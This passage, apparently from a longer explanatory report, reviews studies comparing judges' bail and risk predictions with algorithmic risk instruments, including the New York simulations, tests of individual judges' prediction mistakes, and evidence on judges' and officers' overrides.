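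Feedback mainly corrected participants' idea of how common reoffending was, which improved their calibration. Lin and colleagues warn that improving how well judges rank defendants could be harder.

Researchers from the original study disputed the new results, according to Scientific American. Dressel also told Yale Scientific, for its article *An Algorithmic Jury*, that accuracy below 70% is "really low" when mistakes have such serious consequences. Neither experiment resolves that objection, which is similar to the Pretrial Justice Institute's.

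*The Role of In-Group Bias and Balanced Data* (Biswas and colleagues, 2020) also used Broward County defendants and gave respondents no feedback. Half of the respondents were Black and half white, and each saw a set of defendants balanced by race and by whether they had reoffended. Respondents were less accurate than those in earlier surveys, which fits Lin and colleagues' finding about feedback, but their error rates differed considerably less between Black and white defendants. Respondents slightly favoured defendants of their own race.

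The researchers attribute the fairer predictions to the balanced sets and the lack of feedback. Because earlier surveys differed in both respects, the comparison cannot separate the two effects. In real courts, recorded reoffending may differ between groups, and judges' predictions might be less fair.

### People who see the score

Green and Chen tested whether people predict better when they can see a score. They used records of 47,141 Black and white felony defendants who were arrested in 40 large US counties between 1990 and 2009 and then released by the courts. Of these defendants, 29.8% missed court or were arrested again before their cases ended.

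They used these records to build a research algorithm with five inputs: age, type of offence, past failures to appear, prior arrests and prior convictions. Its AUC was 0.67, close to that of many instruments in use, and it was well calibrated. The researchers then recruited 554 people on Mechanical Turk. Each estimated the risk of pretrial misconduct for 25 defendants, in steps of 10 percentage points, for a total of 13,850 predictions. Everyone saw the five inputs and the defendant's race and gender, and a randomly chosen group also saw the algorithm's estimate.

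Green and Chen scored predictions as 1 minus the Brier score, so higher scores are better. They counted an estimate above 50% as a false positive if the predicted outcome did not occur.

| | Average score | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 0.756 | 17.7% |
| People shown the algorithm's estimate | 0.786 | 14.8% |
| Algorithm alone | 0.807 | 10.1% |

Showing people the estimate therefore closed almost 60% of the gap between their average score and the algorithm's. But 64% of the participants who saw it still did worse than the algorithm on the 25 cases they were given, while 24% did better.

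If the defendants in the experiment had the same base rate as the full dataset, a 30% risk estimate for every defendant would have scored about 0.79. Participants who saw the algorithm's estimate scored slightly lower than that, and those who did not see it scored much lower. These low scores do not prove that participants were bad at ranking defendants by risk, because their estimates may have been too extreme or too high overall.

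The more confident participants were, the worse they tended to do, and their opinions of the algorithm's accuracy were not clearly related to how accurate it had been on their cases. These results give reason to doubt that people will follow a score when it is right and override it when it is wrong. Of the 156 participants who described their method, only 10 said they had followed the algorithm completely, and those 10 did best as a group.

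The algorithm's estimate also affected predictions differently by race. When it was higher than what participants tended to predict on their own, it raised predictions about 26% more for Black defendants than for white defendants. Participants were also 36% more likely to go above the algorithm's estimate when the defendant was Black. Green and Chen attribute the second difference to criminal history. Participants raised their estimates for defendants with more prior arrests and convictions, even though the algorithm had already counted that record, and Black defendants in the data had more of both.

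### From written descriptions to a courtroom

These experiments allow a cleaner comparison of people and formulas than court records do, because both receive the same facts and both produce a prediction. To do this, researchers have to use written descriptions that leave out much of what happens in court, including most of a judge's private information and most of the noise.

People probably predict better in these experiments than they would in court, because the experiments remove distracting information. A real case may include police reports, victims' statements, lawyers' arguments and a defendant whose manner makes an impression. Some of this is irrelevant and some is misleading. Lin and colleagues point out that a short description works like a checklist, because somebody has already picked out the facts that matter. Even their longer descriptions contained only information relevant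 to reoffending. The participants therefore had some help, and might have done worse with an ordinary court file.

Removing private information has the opposite effect, because participants could not use facts missing from the description. The experiments cannot show whether such facts would help a judge more than the noise would hurt.

Judges also have experience that online participants lack. *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions* (2021) suggests that lay people's performance can arguably serve as a benchmark for experts. That is a reasonable starting point if judges rarely learn from their cases, and Lin told Yale Scientific that judges find out what a defendant did long after a bail decision, if at all. But lay people's results don't measure how well judges predict, and a judge who has handled thousands of cases may know the local base rate better than a lay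 person does.

The choice of defendants also matters. Because of the selective labels problem, Green and Chen could use only people whom courts had released. Neither the participants nor the algorithm was therefore tested on the obvious risks among defendants whom judges had considered too dangerous to release. It is unclear whether this omission favoured the participants or the algorithm.

None of these online experiments tested the PSA. Three used COMPAS, one of those also used the LSI-R, and Green and Chen built their own algorithm. Only Green and Chen asked about pretrial misconduct, while the others mostly asked about arrests over a longer period. The experiments support the general claim that formulas combine a given set of facts better than most people do. They are weaker evidence on whether a nine-factor checklist like the PSA would predict better than a judge at a bail hearing.

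A more direct test would use judges' own predictions. Lin and colleagues suggest that courts could require judges to estimate each defendant's risk and later tell them what happened. In their 2021 review, Viljoen and colleagues urge researchers to ask professionals for a risk rating, for example on a ten-point scale, instead of inferring one from a decision to release. Courts could then compare judges and instruments on real defendants, although they would still learn the outcomes only for those released.

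## What court records show about judges' predictions

Economists have tried to measure how well judges predict by studying thousands of their release decisions. These studies have an advantage over the online experiments because they cover judges deciding real cases, with the private information and noise of a courtroom. But the economists have to infer each judge's predictions from the judge's decisions.

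### Inferring a prediction from a decision

The researchers start with a simple model in which a judge estimates each defendant's risk and detains everyone above some limit. Lenient judges set a higher limit than strict ones. Wherever the limit is, a judge who predicts well will release people who are safer than those they detain. A judge who releases many high-risk people and jails many low-risk people is ranking defendants' risk badly.

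The selective labels problem makes this hard to check. Researchers can estimate what detained people would have done if released, but *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) points out that every method relies on assumptions nobody can verify.

Judges' other aims, which cause the omitted payoff problem, can also mislead researchers. Suppose a study measures only missed court dates, and a judge jails a man who would certainly attend but who has threatened a witness. Researchers would count this as a needless detention. They might also count it as a mistake if a judge released a woman who was likely to miss court because her children had no other carer to look after them while she was in jail. An algorithm could therefore do better than judges on missed court dates while making decisions that most people would think are worse.

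New York City is a good place to study judges' predictions because state law required bail judges to consider only whether a defendant would return to court. The city also has many judges who hear similar cases, which helps with the selective labels problem.

### The New York algorithm

The best-known study is *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018). A 2017 working paper with the same title gives fuller results. The researchers began with all 1,460,462 arrests in New York City between November 2008 and November 2013, and kept the 758,027 cases in which a judge had to decide whether to release the defendant. Judges released 73.6% of these defendants, and 15.2% of those released missed court.

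The team used 443,751 cases to build a research algorithm and another 110,938 to test it, and set the rest aside. The algorithm combines many small decision trees, each fitted mainly to the cases that the earlier trees predicted worst. Its inputs were the current charge, the criminal record (including earlier missed court dates) and age, but not race or gender. The team could train it only on released defendants, but it could then estimate the risk of every defendant. Its AUC among released defendants was 0.707.

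The algorithm gave the riskiest 1% of defendants an average 62.6% risk of missing court. Judges released 48.5% of them. Of those released, 56.3% missed court and 62.7% were arrested for a new offence. They missed court slightly less often than predicted, so the judges may have had some success in picking out the safer defendants in this group.

This does not prove that the judges predicted badly, because a judge might have known that such a defendant was more likely than not to miss court and still have thought jail too harsh. To test this explanation, Kleinberg and colleagues compared judges with each other.

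### Comparing lenient and strict judges

The judge assigned to a New York case depends mostly on who is working that day, so lenient and strict judges in the same courthouse, in the same month and on the same day of the week, see similar defendants. Kleinberg and colleagues compared judges within 577 such groups of cases, averaging about 13 judges each, and sorted the judges into fifths by leniency. The most lenient fifth released 82.9% of defendants, the next fifth 76.3%, and the strictest fifth 60.6%.

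If judges rank defendants correctly, a stricter judge should jail the same people as a lenient one, plus the riskiest of those the lenient judge would release. The researchers took the defendants the most lenient judges had released and removed those with the highest predicted risk until the release rate matched that of a stricter group of judges. They then compared how often the remaining defendants missed court dates with how often the defendants released by the stricter judges did.

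This step avoids most of the selective labels problem. The lenient judges had released everyone on the list, so the researchers knew what each person did after release.

Example – matching a stricter judge

Suppose lenient judges and strict judges each hear 1,000 similar defendants. The lenient judges release 900 of theirs:

| Predicted risk | People released | Missed court |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 50 |
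| 20% | 300 | 60 |
| 8% | 500 | 40 |
| Total | 900 | 150 |

The strict judges release 800 people, 130 of whom miss court. By jailing 100 more people than the lenient judges, they prevent 20 missed court dates.

Removing the 100 people with a predicted risk of 50% from the lenient judges' list also leaves 800 people released, but only 100 miss court. The same number of extra detentions thus prevents 50 missed court dates. Removing 100 people at random would prevent about 17. The strict judges' extra detentions are therefore only slightly better than a random choice, and much worse than the algorithm's.

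Judges in the second most lenient fifth jailed a share of defendants 6.6 percentage points higher than those in the most lenient fifth, and their defendants missed 9.9% fewer court dates. Jailing the same number of extra defendants, starting with those at highest predicted risk, would have cut missed court dates by 20.1%. Choosing the extra defendants at random would have cut them by about 8%, so these judges gained little from being able to choose whom to jail. All their extra detentions could have come from the riskiest 12% of defendants, but only a third did.

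On average, the four stricter groups of judges had a detention rate 13 percentage points higher than the most lenient group's and 18.7% fewer missed court dates. Detaining the same number of defendants but using the algorithm to choose them would have cut missed court dates by 32.9%. Differences in how harsh judges wanted to be cannot easily explain this gap, because the comparison holds the release rate fixed.

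The comparison could still make the algorithm look better than it is if the most lenient judges were unusually good at spotting danger signs that the records leave out, because they would already have jailed the people with those signs. To check, Kleinberg and colleagues built another version of the algorithm using only defendants whom the lenient judges had released, and applied it to those whom stricter judges had released. If the lenient judges had this skill, the new version should have predicted too few missed court dates for the stricter judges' defendants, but its predictions were about right.

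### Simulating a court that follows the algorithm

The comparison of lenient and strict judges deals only with jailing more people, but a court would also want to release low-risk people whom judges now jail. To estimate what would happen if it did, Kleinberg and colleagues assumed that jailed defendants would have behaved like released defendants with similar records. They then ranked all defendants by predicted risk and simulated a court that jailed those with the highest predicted risk first.

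At the judges' own jailing rate, the simulated court had up to 24.7% less crime. It could instead have jailed up to 41.9% fewer people with no increase in crime. In the New York results, "crime" means missing court.

Of every 1,000 defendants, the judges jailed 264, and 113 of those they released missed court. A court following the algorithm could have jailed the same number and had about 85 miss court, or jailed about 154 and had 113 miss court. It could also have achieved part of each reduction, but not both in full.

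These figures depend on the assumption about jailed defendants. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of gang tattoos. Suppose judges know that young defendants with a certain tattoo are likely to cause trouble, and jail all of them. Tattoos are not in the records, so the simulation would treat these defendants as no riskier than other young defendants. A court that released them would see more trouble than the simulation predicted.

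The team therefore repeated the simulation with much more pessimistic assumptions about people whom even the most lenient judges jailed.

Example – allowing for what judges know

Out of 100 defendants with a predicted risk of 20%, judges as a whole release 60, while the most lenient judges would release 80. A court following the algorithm would release all 100.

The records show whether the first 60 missed court. The original simulation assigns the other 40 a risk of 20%, so 8 of them miss court. The pessimistic version uses this figure only for the 20 whom lenient judges would have released, of whom 4 miss court. It assigns a higher risk to the last 20, because even the most lenient judges would have jailed them. In the worst case, all 20 miss court, which brings the total for the 40 to 24 instead of 8.

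In the worst case, the simulated court had about 14% fewer missed court dates at the same jailing rate, or jailed about 19% fewer people with the same number of missed court dates. These reductions are 58.3% and 44.2%, respectively, of those estimated without the worst-case assumption. The true gains are probably larger, because the worst case assumes that the most lenient judges never jailed anyone needlessly.

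The estimated reduction in missed court dates is fairly reliable because most of it comes from jailing high-risk people whom judges released, and their outcomes are on record. The estimate that a court could jail 41.9% fewer people is less reliable because it depends more on how jailed people would have behaved if released.

Kleinberg and colleagues found a similar pattern in 151,461 felony cases from 40 large US counties between 1990 and 2009. This time they predicted any pretrial misconduct, not just missed court dates. The simulated court had 18.8% less misconduct at the same jailing rate, or jailed 24.5% fewer people with the same amount of misconduct. The national result is weaker evidence than the one from New York because these records do not identify the judges, so the researchers could not compare lenient judges with strict ones.

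### Whether judges had other aims

Despite New York's law, judges still worried about new crimes. If they were trying to prevent violence, an algorithm that predicted only missed court dates might beat them on a measure they cared less about. But ranking defendants by their risk of missing court also reduced new arrests by 11.1%, and arrests for murder, rape or robbery by 13.3%, while releasing the same share of defendants as the judges did. A version built to predict those three crimes reduced arrests for them by 57.3% and still did better than the judges on missed court dates.

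Judges might also have been trying to avoid jailing too many Black and Hispanic defendants, but that probably explains little of the simulated court's advantage. Black and Hispanic people made up 88.9% of those judges jailed and 90.1% of those the simulated court jailed. When the researchers barred the simulated court from jailing more Black or more Hispanic defendants than the judges had, its advantage hardly changed.

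There is also evidence that judges treated Black and white defendants differently. In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2020) used the near-random assignment of defendants to New York judges to estimate the average risk of each racial group, including the people judges had jailed. They attribute two-thirds of the gap in release rates between white and Black defendants to judges' decisions rather than to differences in risk.

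A judge might also have recognized that a defendant was risky and set bail at $5,000 to keep them in jail, wrongly expecting that they couldn't pay. Such mistakes about defendants' finances cannot explain the main result, because judges also released very risky people without requiring any money. Of the riskiest 1% in that group, 59.2% missed court.

No series of checks can cover every aim a judge might have. The New York records, for instance, did not include defendants' jobs or families. A 1981 experiment in Philadelphia gave 8 of 16 judges bail guidelines based on predicted risk, and those judges' decisions moved towards the guidelines. Kleinberg and colleagues take this as indirect evidence that the judges had not already been making the best decisions by their own standards. The evidence is weak, since judges may follow official guidelines simply because they are official.

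### Testing one judge at a time

Kleinberg and colleagues combined the decisions of many judges. That works best if judges have similar priorities and private information, which they may not. Rambachan (2024), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, developed a test that examines each judge separately and allows priorities and private information to differ between judges. A judge fails only if no combination of priorities and private information that the test allows could make their decisions consistent with accurate predictions.

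The test is based on a limit on the risk a judge will accept. If a judge predicts accurately, everyone they release is at or below that limit, and everyone they detain is at or above it. So no group of released defendants should miss court more often than a group of detained defendants would have if released. A judge might reasonably set different limits for younger and older people, so the test compares only defendants who are alike in characteristics such as age.

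Nobody knows how often the detained defendants would have missed court, but the records of more lenient judges show the highest that rate could be.

Example – a ranking that no priorities can explain

A strict judge hears the cases of 100 low-risk defendants of the same race and age group. The judge releases 80, and 5 of those miss court. Lenient judges release 95 of every 100 similar defendants, and 8 miss court. Even if the 5 people the lenient judges jail would all have missed court, the total for the group would be 13.

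So at most 13 of the strict judge's 100 defendants would miss court if all were released. Five of them are among the 80 the judge did release, which leaves at most 8 among the 20 detained, or 40%.

The same judge also releases some high-risk defendants of the same race and age group, 50% of whom miss court, while jailing people whose average risk is 40% or less. A stricter or more lenient limit on acceptable risk cannot explain this. Private information cannot explain it either, because the 40% is calculated as if everyone whom lenient judges jailed would have missed court.

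Rambachan applied the test to the 25 New York judges who had heard the most cases, and estimated that at least five of them (20%) made systematic prediction mistakes.

Some accounts give 32%, which comes from analyses that used different assumptions. In a draft, Rambachan (2022) reports that at least 32% of judges made mistakes when the test also covered their predictions about who could pay bail. Rambachan and Ludwig's technical report, *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data* (2024), also gives 32% under the assumption that judges may treat felonies and misdemeanours differently. Its results for missed court dates range from 20% to 32%, depending on which facts about a defendant could affect a judge's priorities.

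The 20% is a minimum, and the other 80% of judges did not necessarily predict well. The test resolves uncertainty in judges' favor, and Rambachan and Ludwig also applied a strict correction because testing 25 judges at once will produce some failures by chance. Without the correction, about half of the judges failed. When they counted a new arrest as well as a missed court date, at least 64% failed even with the correction.

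The test can also make a judge's predictions look worse than they are. Suppose a judge often learns in court that a defendant is caring for a sick parent, a fact missing from the records. This makes the defendant more likely to miss a hearing, but it also makes the judge more reluctant to order detention. If the judge releases such defendants out of mercy, despite knowing the risk, the decisions might look like bad predictions. To account for the results, such cases would have to be fairly common and concentrated among people with high predicted risk.

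The judges who failed made their clearest mistakes with the lowest-risk and highest-risk defendants. Rambachan and Ludwig divided defendants into tenths by predicted risk, and every judge's largest error was in the lowest two tenths or the highest two. When the researchers tested only the middle six tenths, all the judges passed. The judges who failed knew that some defendants were riskier than others but underestimated how much riskier.

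Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that judges mispredict partly because their decisions are noisy. They trained a second algorithm to predict what judges would decide, using no information about who later missed court. Jailing first the people it predicted judges were most likely to jail would have worked better than the judges' real decisions. For example, the second most lenient fifth of judges jailed more people than the most lenient fifth, and missed court dates were 9.9% lower. Jailing the same number of people by predicted decisions would have cut missed court dates by 13.4%. This suggests that, on average, judges did worse when something outside the record led them to depart from their usual pattern. A judge who often reacts to irrelevant details will also separate high-risk from low-risk people less sharply, which fits Rambachan's finding.

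### Replacing judges in some cases or in all

Rambachan simulated what would happen if an algorithm replaced the judges who had failed the test. Each simulation's score combined the harm of missed court dates with the harm of needless detention. People disagree about how to weigh these harms, so Rambachan tried a range of weights.

When the algorithm decided only the cases at the extremes, the results were at least as good as the judges' own, and up to 20% better. When it decided every case, the results were better than the judges' under some weights but up to 25% worse under others.

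Replacing judges in every case can do harm because the algorithm then also decides the middle cases, where the test found no mistakes to correct and judges may have useful private information about the defendants. The benefit of correcting large mistakes outweighs the loss of that information at the extremes, but may not over all cases.

The scoring method probably made full replacement look worse than it would be in practice, so the 25% is not a forecast. Rambachan compared the lowest plausible score for the algorithm with the lowest plausible score for the judges. This cautious approach counts against any rule that releases people whom judges have jailed, because nobody knows how those people would behave.

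These results support using an algorithm to warn judges about extreme cases and leaving other cases to them. Kleinberg and colleagues also considered a warning for judges who are about to release someone with a very high predicted risk. If judges always followed the warning, jailing one more defendant in every 100 would cut missed court dates by nearly 5%. But judges would sometimes override it, and these simulations cannot show whether they would do so in the right cases.

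### How far the results apply to instruments in use

In both studies, the algorithm that predicted better than the judges was a research model built from New York records and tested on other New York cases. It was not the PSA or any other instrument now in use.

Simpler tools may also predict better than judges. Kleinberg and colleagues found that logistic regression, the method behind the PSA's weights, beat the judges too, although the machine-learning algorithm's gains were 25% larger. But their regression used a fuller criminal record than the PSA does. Also unlike the PSA, it used local data and did not round its results to a six-point scale.

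The simpler method, regression, also did worst at the extremes of risk, where judges most need help. The regression and the machine-learning algorithm agreed on only 30.6% of the defendants they placed in the riskiest 1%. Of the released defendants whom only the algorithm placed in that group, 54.4% missed court, compared with 40% of those whom only the regression placed there. A checklist with rounded scores would probably be even worse at picking out the riskiest defendants.

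The New York judges also had some help. A local non-profit organisation gave them a release recommendation based on a six-item checklist. It covered whether the defendant had a phone, a local address, a full-time activity such as a job, other open cases, or earlier warrants for missing court, and whether anyone was expected to come to court in support. Kleinberg and colleagues thought that the checklist predicted only modestly well and that judges gave it little weight. The judges therefore made the mistakes described above even though New York already had an instrument. The city later brought in a new assessment, which *Redesigning NYC's Pretrial Release Assessment* (ideas42, 2021) describes.

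The age of the data is another limitation. A version of the algorithm built on cases up to 2012 did at least as well on cases from early 2013, but that is a short gap, and New York changed its bail law substantially in 2019. Rambachan and Ludwig say researchers still need to find out whether the results hold under the new rules.

### Why sentencing records are harder to read

The omitted payoff problem is much more serious at sentencing than at bail, because judges also consider things that court data seldom measure, such as deterrence or an offender's remorse. Kleinberg and colleagues chose to study bail for this reason. They warn that even if an algorithm predicted reoffending better than a judge, this would not show that the judge had chosen the wrong sentence.

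Rambachan's test runs into the same difficulty. It works only if some recorded facts affect the judge's prediction without affecting how severely the judge wants to treat the person. If every fact could affect both, some set of priorities could explain almost any pattern of decisions, and no judge would fail the test. Researchers can reasonably assume that earlier missed court dates matter at a bail hearing mainly because they help predict future ones. At sentencing, a long criminal record helps predict reoffending, but many judges also think a person with a long record deserves a heavier punishment. Few useful facts at sentencing bear only on risk.

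Comparing lenient and strict judges is also less informative for sentencing than for bail, because the sentence can change whether someone reoffends. In bail studies, researchers want to know what a defendant would do if released, and they can learn this from similar defendants whom lenient judges released. But a prison sentence may make someone more or less likely to offend, and a person who serves five years comes out three years older than if they had served two. If someone serves a long sentence and never offends again, the judge may have overestimated the risk, or prison may have changed the person.

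## Whether judges know things the instruments miss

Judges see facts that no checklist records, such as a police report that the defendant threatened a witness or a new job that the defendant's lawyer describes. If judges overrode an instrument's score mainly when such facts justified it, a judge with the instrument would predict better than the instrument alone.

The strongest argument for letting judges override a score is that they know things the instrument misses, and many judges seem to see their work this way. For *The Intuitive-Override Model*, DeMichele, Comfort and colleagues interviewed judges in three places that used the PSA. The judges described a tension between relying on the score and trying to learn about defendants' lives.

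But extra facts help only if the judge gives them the right weight. The judges in these interviews also assessed how blameworthy defendants were, and a blameworthy defendant may still be quite likely to come back to court. DeMichele and colleagues suggest that judges, who often decide quickly and by intuition, could use the score to question a hunch, which is the opposite of overriding the score because of one.

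### A city where judges could override the instrument

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2025) tested the argument in a large mid-Atlantic city that had used a pretrial instrument since the mid-2000s. The city built the instrument for local use and tested it on local defendants. The version in the study, which judges used from 2016 to early 2020, gave each defendant two scores from 1 to 6, one for failure to appear and one for new arrest. It recommended detention for anyone with a 6 for new arrest, about 16% of defendants, and release for everyone else.

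The judge received a report with the scores, the recommendation and private information, including the defendant's address, the details of the charge and any concerns the pretrial officer had. In one example, the scores did not take into account that the defendant was homeless and charged with endangering children, or that the officer had noted evidence of mental illness and a threat to a victim, a witness or the community.

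Judges often disagreed with the recommendation. They released 54% of the people the instrument recommended detaining, and detained 12% of those it recommended releasing.

The judges usually decided from the report, before a video hearing that lasted less than five minutes. Prosecutors almost never attended, and public defenders said little. The study therefore tests how well judges use private information from a written report. Judges might learn more from a longer hearing where both sides argue.

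### Comparing each judge with the instrument

The researchers analysed 37,855 cases heard by 62 judges. They compared the rate of pretrial misconduct among the people each judge released with the rate the instrument would have produced if it had released the same share of people. Fixing the release rate, as Kleinberg and colleagues did, separates a judge's skill at predicting from the judge's leniency.

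Example – one judge and the instrument

Suppose a judge hears 1,000 cases and releases 800 people, of whom 128 (16%) commit pretrial misconduct. If the judge had instead released the 800 people with the lowest scores on the instrument, and 13.5% of them had committed misconduct, the total would have been 108. The judge's departures from the instrument's ranking therefore led to 20 more people committing misconduct.

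The judge could also have chosen 800 people at random. If 14.7% of all defendants would commit misconduct when released, about 118 of those 800 would have done so. This judge did worse than both the instrument and random choice.

Because of the selective labels problem, the researchers had to estimate how defendants jailed by a judge would have behaved if released. As in New York, cases went mostly to whichever judge was working that shift, so the researchers could use other judges' decisions about similar defendants.

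They took all the defendants at or below a given score and plotted each judge's release rate for this group against the misconduct rate among those the judge released. They then drew a straight line through the points and extended it to a release rate of 100% to estimate the misconduct rate if judges had released the whole group. The estimate was 13.8% for everyone the instrument recommended releasing and 14.7% for all defendants.

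### What the overrides did

On average, judges' overrides raised the rate of pretrial misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the instrument and 10% did better. Nearly 70% did worse than if they had chosen whom to release at random.

These details come from Angelova and colleagues' 2023 working paper. The abstract of the 2025 journal article repeats the 90% and 10% figures and reports that most judges' overrides were no better than random.

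The comparison with the instrument gives similar results however the researchers define misconduct, but the comparison with random choice does not:

| Analysis | Judges worse than the instrument | Judges worse than random choice |
|---|---|---|
| Any pretrial misconduct (main result) | 90% | 69% |
| New arrest only | 89% | 84% |
| New violent arrest only | 94% | 92% |
| Failure to appear only | 76% | 20% |
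| Any misconduct, without adjusting for shifts | 97% | 41% |

Most judges therefore predicted who would miss court better than chance but worse than the instrument. They did worst at predicting violence, where people might most expect a judge's knowledge of the case to help.

The claim about random choice also depends heavily on the straight line. Judges released 83% of defendants, and 15.9% of those committed misconduct. For the rate among all defendants to be 14.7%, only about 9% of the people in jail would have committed misconduct if released. Yet the instrument rated the people in jail as riskier, recommending detention for 42% of them and for only 10% of the people judges released.

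If the people in jail would instead have behaved like released people with the same recommendation, about 21% of them would have committed misconduct, and the rate among all defendants would be about 16.7%. The average judge, at 15.9%, would then do slightly better than random choice. The instrument's rate would rise only to about 14.4%, so it would still do better than the average judge.

Some evidence supports the lower estimate. Judges who released more than 95% of defendants had misconduct rates no higher than those of judges who released just over 70%, which suggests that the extra people strict judges jailed were not especially risky. The 16.7% figure is also at the edge of the researchers' margin of error. We can reasonably conclude that most of these judges did worse than the instrument, but it is less certain that most did worse than chance.

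Without using the differences between judges, the researchers could have concluded almost nothing, because the share of judges who did worse than the instrument ranged from zero, assuming the worst about everyone in jail, to 98%, assuming the best. When they extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge and assumed the worst about everyone else, the share was still 87%.

Aims other than preventing misconduct probably do not explain the result, since the law there allowed judges to consider only the risk of misconduct. A judge might still have worried more about assaults than about missed hearings, so the researchers also weighted each type of misconduct by its estimated cost to society. On that measure, 91% of judges did worse than the instrument.

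All of these judges had seen the score, so the study does not measure how well judges predict unaided. The instrument clearly influenced them, since release rates fell by nearly 14 percentage points at the score where its recommendation changed from release to detention. They might have predicted even worse without it. The study therefore shows that most of these judges would have done better by following the instrument's ranking more closely, but not whether the instrument improved their decisions.

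It also covers only one city, whose instrument was built from local data. Judges elsewhere might find it easier to improve on a less suitable instrument, such as the failure-to-appear scale in Pennington County.

### What the better judges did differently

To find out why some judges did better, the researchers divided the judges into two groups. The stronger group contained every judge with more than a 10% chance of doing better than the instrument, so it probably included some who did slightly worse than it.

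The two groups overrode the instrument about equally often and at similar scores. They also responded similarly to the facts that the instrument scores. For example, both groups were 13 to 15 percentage points less likely to release people who were on probation or parole than people with the same score who were not.

The researchers then built a model to predict each group's decisions from those facts alone. If the judges had followed these predictions, the two groups would have had nearly identical misconduct rates. The stronger judges' actual decisions turned out better than the predicted ones, and the weaker judges' turned out worse. Something outside the scored facts helped the stronger judges and misled the weaker ones. Kleinberg and colleagues also found that New York judges did worse on average when they departed from their usual pattern.

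For example, weaker judges were about 9 percentage points less likely to release a defendant with an out-of-state address than a similar defendant without one. For stronger judges, the difference was about 3 points. The researchers found that an out-of-state address was not a particularly good predictor of misconduct. Weaker judges also gave too little weight to some facts that did predict it, such as a violent charge against an adult.

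These habits explain only a small part of the gap. Weaker judges' misconduct rates were 3.5 percentage points higher than the instrument's. Their predictable use of the scored facts accounted for 0.7 points of the gap, and adding the private information in the reports raised this to 1.0. The other 2.5 points came from decisions that the researchers could not predict from the reports.

Some of those decisions may have been reactions to other cases. The researchers examined release decisions after a judge heard the case of someone arrested for a homicide or another very serious violent crime while on pretrial release. The judge was usually not the one who had released that person, and the case had almost no bearing on the risk posed by the next defendant. Yet over the following four shifts, weaker judges' release rates fell by 5.6 percentage points, while stronger judges' rates hardly changed.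 This difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

Across all judges, most of the additional people jailed after such a case had low risk scores. Release rates fell by 10 percentage points for non-white defendants and by less than one point for white defendants. Another person's crime may lead a judge to sincerely believe that the next defendant is dangerous.

The stronger judges may have owed some of their success to the conditions they set. They were about 10 percentage points less likely than weaker judges to require money bail, 9 points more likely to order drug or alcohol treatment, and 13 points more likely to order supervision. If treatment and supervision prevented misconduct, these judges would appear better at predicting it than they were. Defendants would still benefit, but that part of the judges' success would be evidence of better release conditions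 rather than private information.

The researchers also surveyed 28 of the judges about how they decide whether to require money bail. The stronger judges put more weight on mental health, drug use and defendants' finances, and less on race. The first three factors bear on what help a defendant needs and whether they can pay, so the answers fit either explanation.

### Whether a court could identify the better judges

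If 10% of judges can improve on the instrument, a court might let those judges override it and ask the rest to follow it. But 10% of 62 judges is about six people, and given the margin of error, the true number could be from almost none to about 14.

A judge's background does little to predict who will be in the stronger group. The researchers found no significant link between performance and a judge's experience, sex, race, political party, law degree or past work as a prosecutor. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the stronger group, but the researchers tested eight characteristics one at a time, which gives roughly a one-in-three chance that at least one will appear significant by luck. When they considered all the characteristics together, the police result was no longer statistically significant.

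Past results are a better guide to a judge's later performance. The researchers split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half, and used the earlier half to predict how the judge would compare with the instrument in the later half. After adjusting for chance variation, they found a correlation of 0.64 between predicted and actual performance (1 would be a perfect match), which suggests that judges' skill persists.

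A court would still find it hard to rank its judges. The judges in the study heard about 610 cases each on average, yet the researchers considered most individual estimates too imprecise to rely on. Before correcting for chance, the judges' earlier results explained only 8% of the variation in their later ones. A court would need several years of records to tell a skilled judge from a lucky one, and it would have no such evidence about a new judge.

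### Overrides before an election

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges running for re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, and returned to their usual practice soon afterwards. The election date should make no difference if judges override an instrument because of what they know about a defendant.

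The study covered 38,953 bail hearings before 55 judges, 17 of whom faced re-election in 2017. Angelova and colleagues compared these 17 with the other 38 over the same months. Both groups heard similar cases, and over the whole period each group released about two-thirds of the people the instrument recommended detaining.

The temporary change suggests that many of these releases depended on how much public criticism a judge was willing to risk. A judge who had learned something reassuring about a defendant would have had the same reason to release that person before the election as after it.

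Because rates of pretrial misconduct changed little, the researchers conclude that this kind of public scrutiny does not lead judges to use an instrument more effectively. But the 17 judges together heard fewer than 200 cases with a detention recommendation in an average quarter, so a modest change in misconduct would have been hard to detect.

### Overrides by federal officers

In the federal courts, pretrial officers interview defendants, check their circumstances and recommend release or detention. Since 2010 they have also had the Pretrial Risk Assessment (PTRA), an instrument that scores 11 factors. Valdez Hoffer and Lowenkamp report in *Revising the Pretrial Risk Assessment (PTRA)* that officers have hesitated to rely on it. Some think it doesn't capture how dangerous a defendant is or cover everything the law requires a judge to consider.

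Officers recommended detention in 65.5% of cases in 2023. Among defendants from 2016 to 2022, those whom courts detained had an average score of 8.75 and those they released averaged 6.13, but the two groups' scores overlapped by about 60%. Courts therefore treated many people with the same score differently. The overlap alone cannot show whether officers and judges knew something important about these people or were inconsistent.

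There is more direct evidence about federal probation officers, who use the Post Conviction Risk Assessment to decide how closely to supervise people after conviction. Officers may override the result if they think it is wrong. *Risk Assessment Overrides* (Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues, 2020) examined 259,571 people under supervision. Officers had overridden the instrument for 10.6% of them, nearly always to raise the risk level, and the adjusted levels predicted new arrests less well than the original ones.

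Almost half of these overrides followed a policy on people convicted of sex offences, and about as many were at the officer's discretion. In the discretionary group, 15.0% had a new arrest within two years, compared with 18.9% of everyone in the study. Their original scores had also been lower than average, so the instrument had correctly rated them as lower risk.

An earlier study of 58,524 assessments, which Cohen and colleagues describe, tests more directly whether officers know things that the instrument misses. If officers had noticed additional dangers, the people they moved to a higher level should have reoffended more often than others who started at the same level. The two groups reoffended at similar rates. Closer supervision might have prevented some crimes by the people moved up, which would hide good judgement by the officers. But closer supervision can also uncover more offences,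 which would make the officers' judgement look better than it was.

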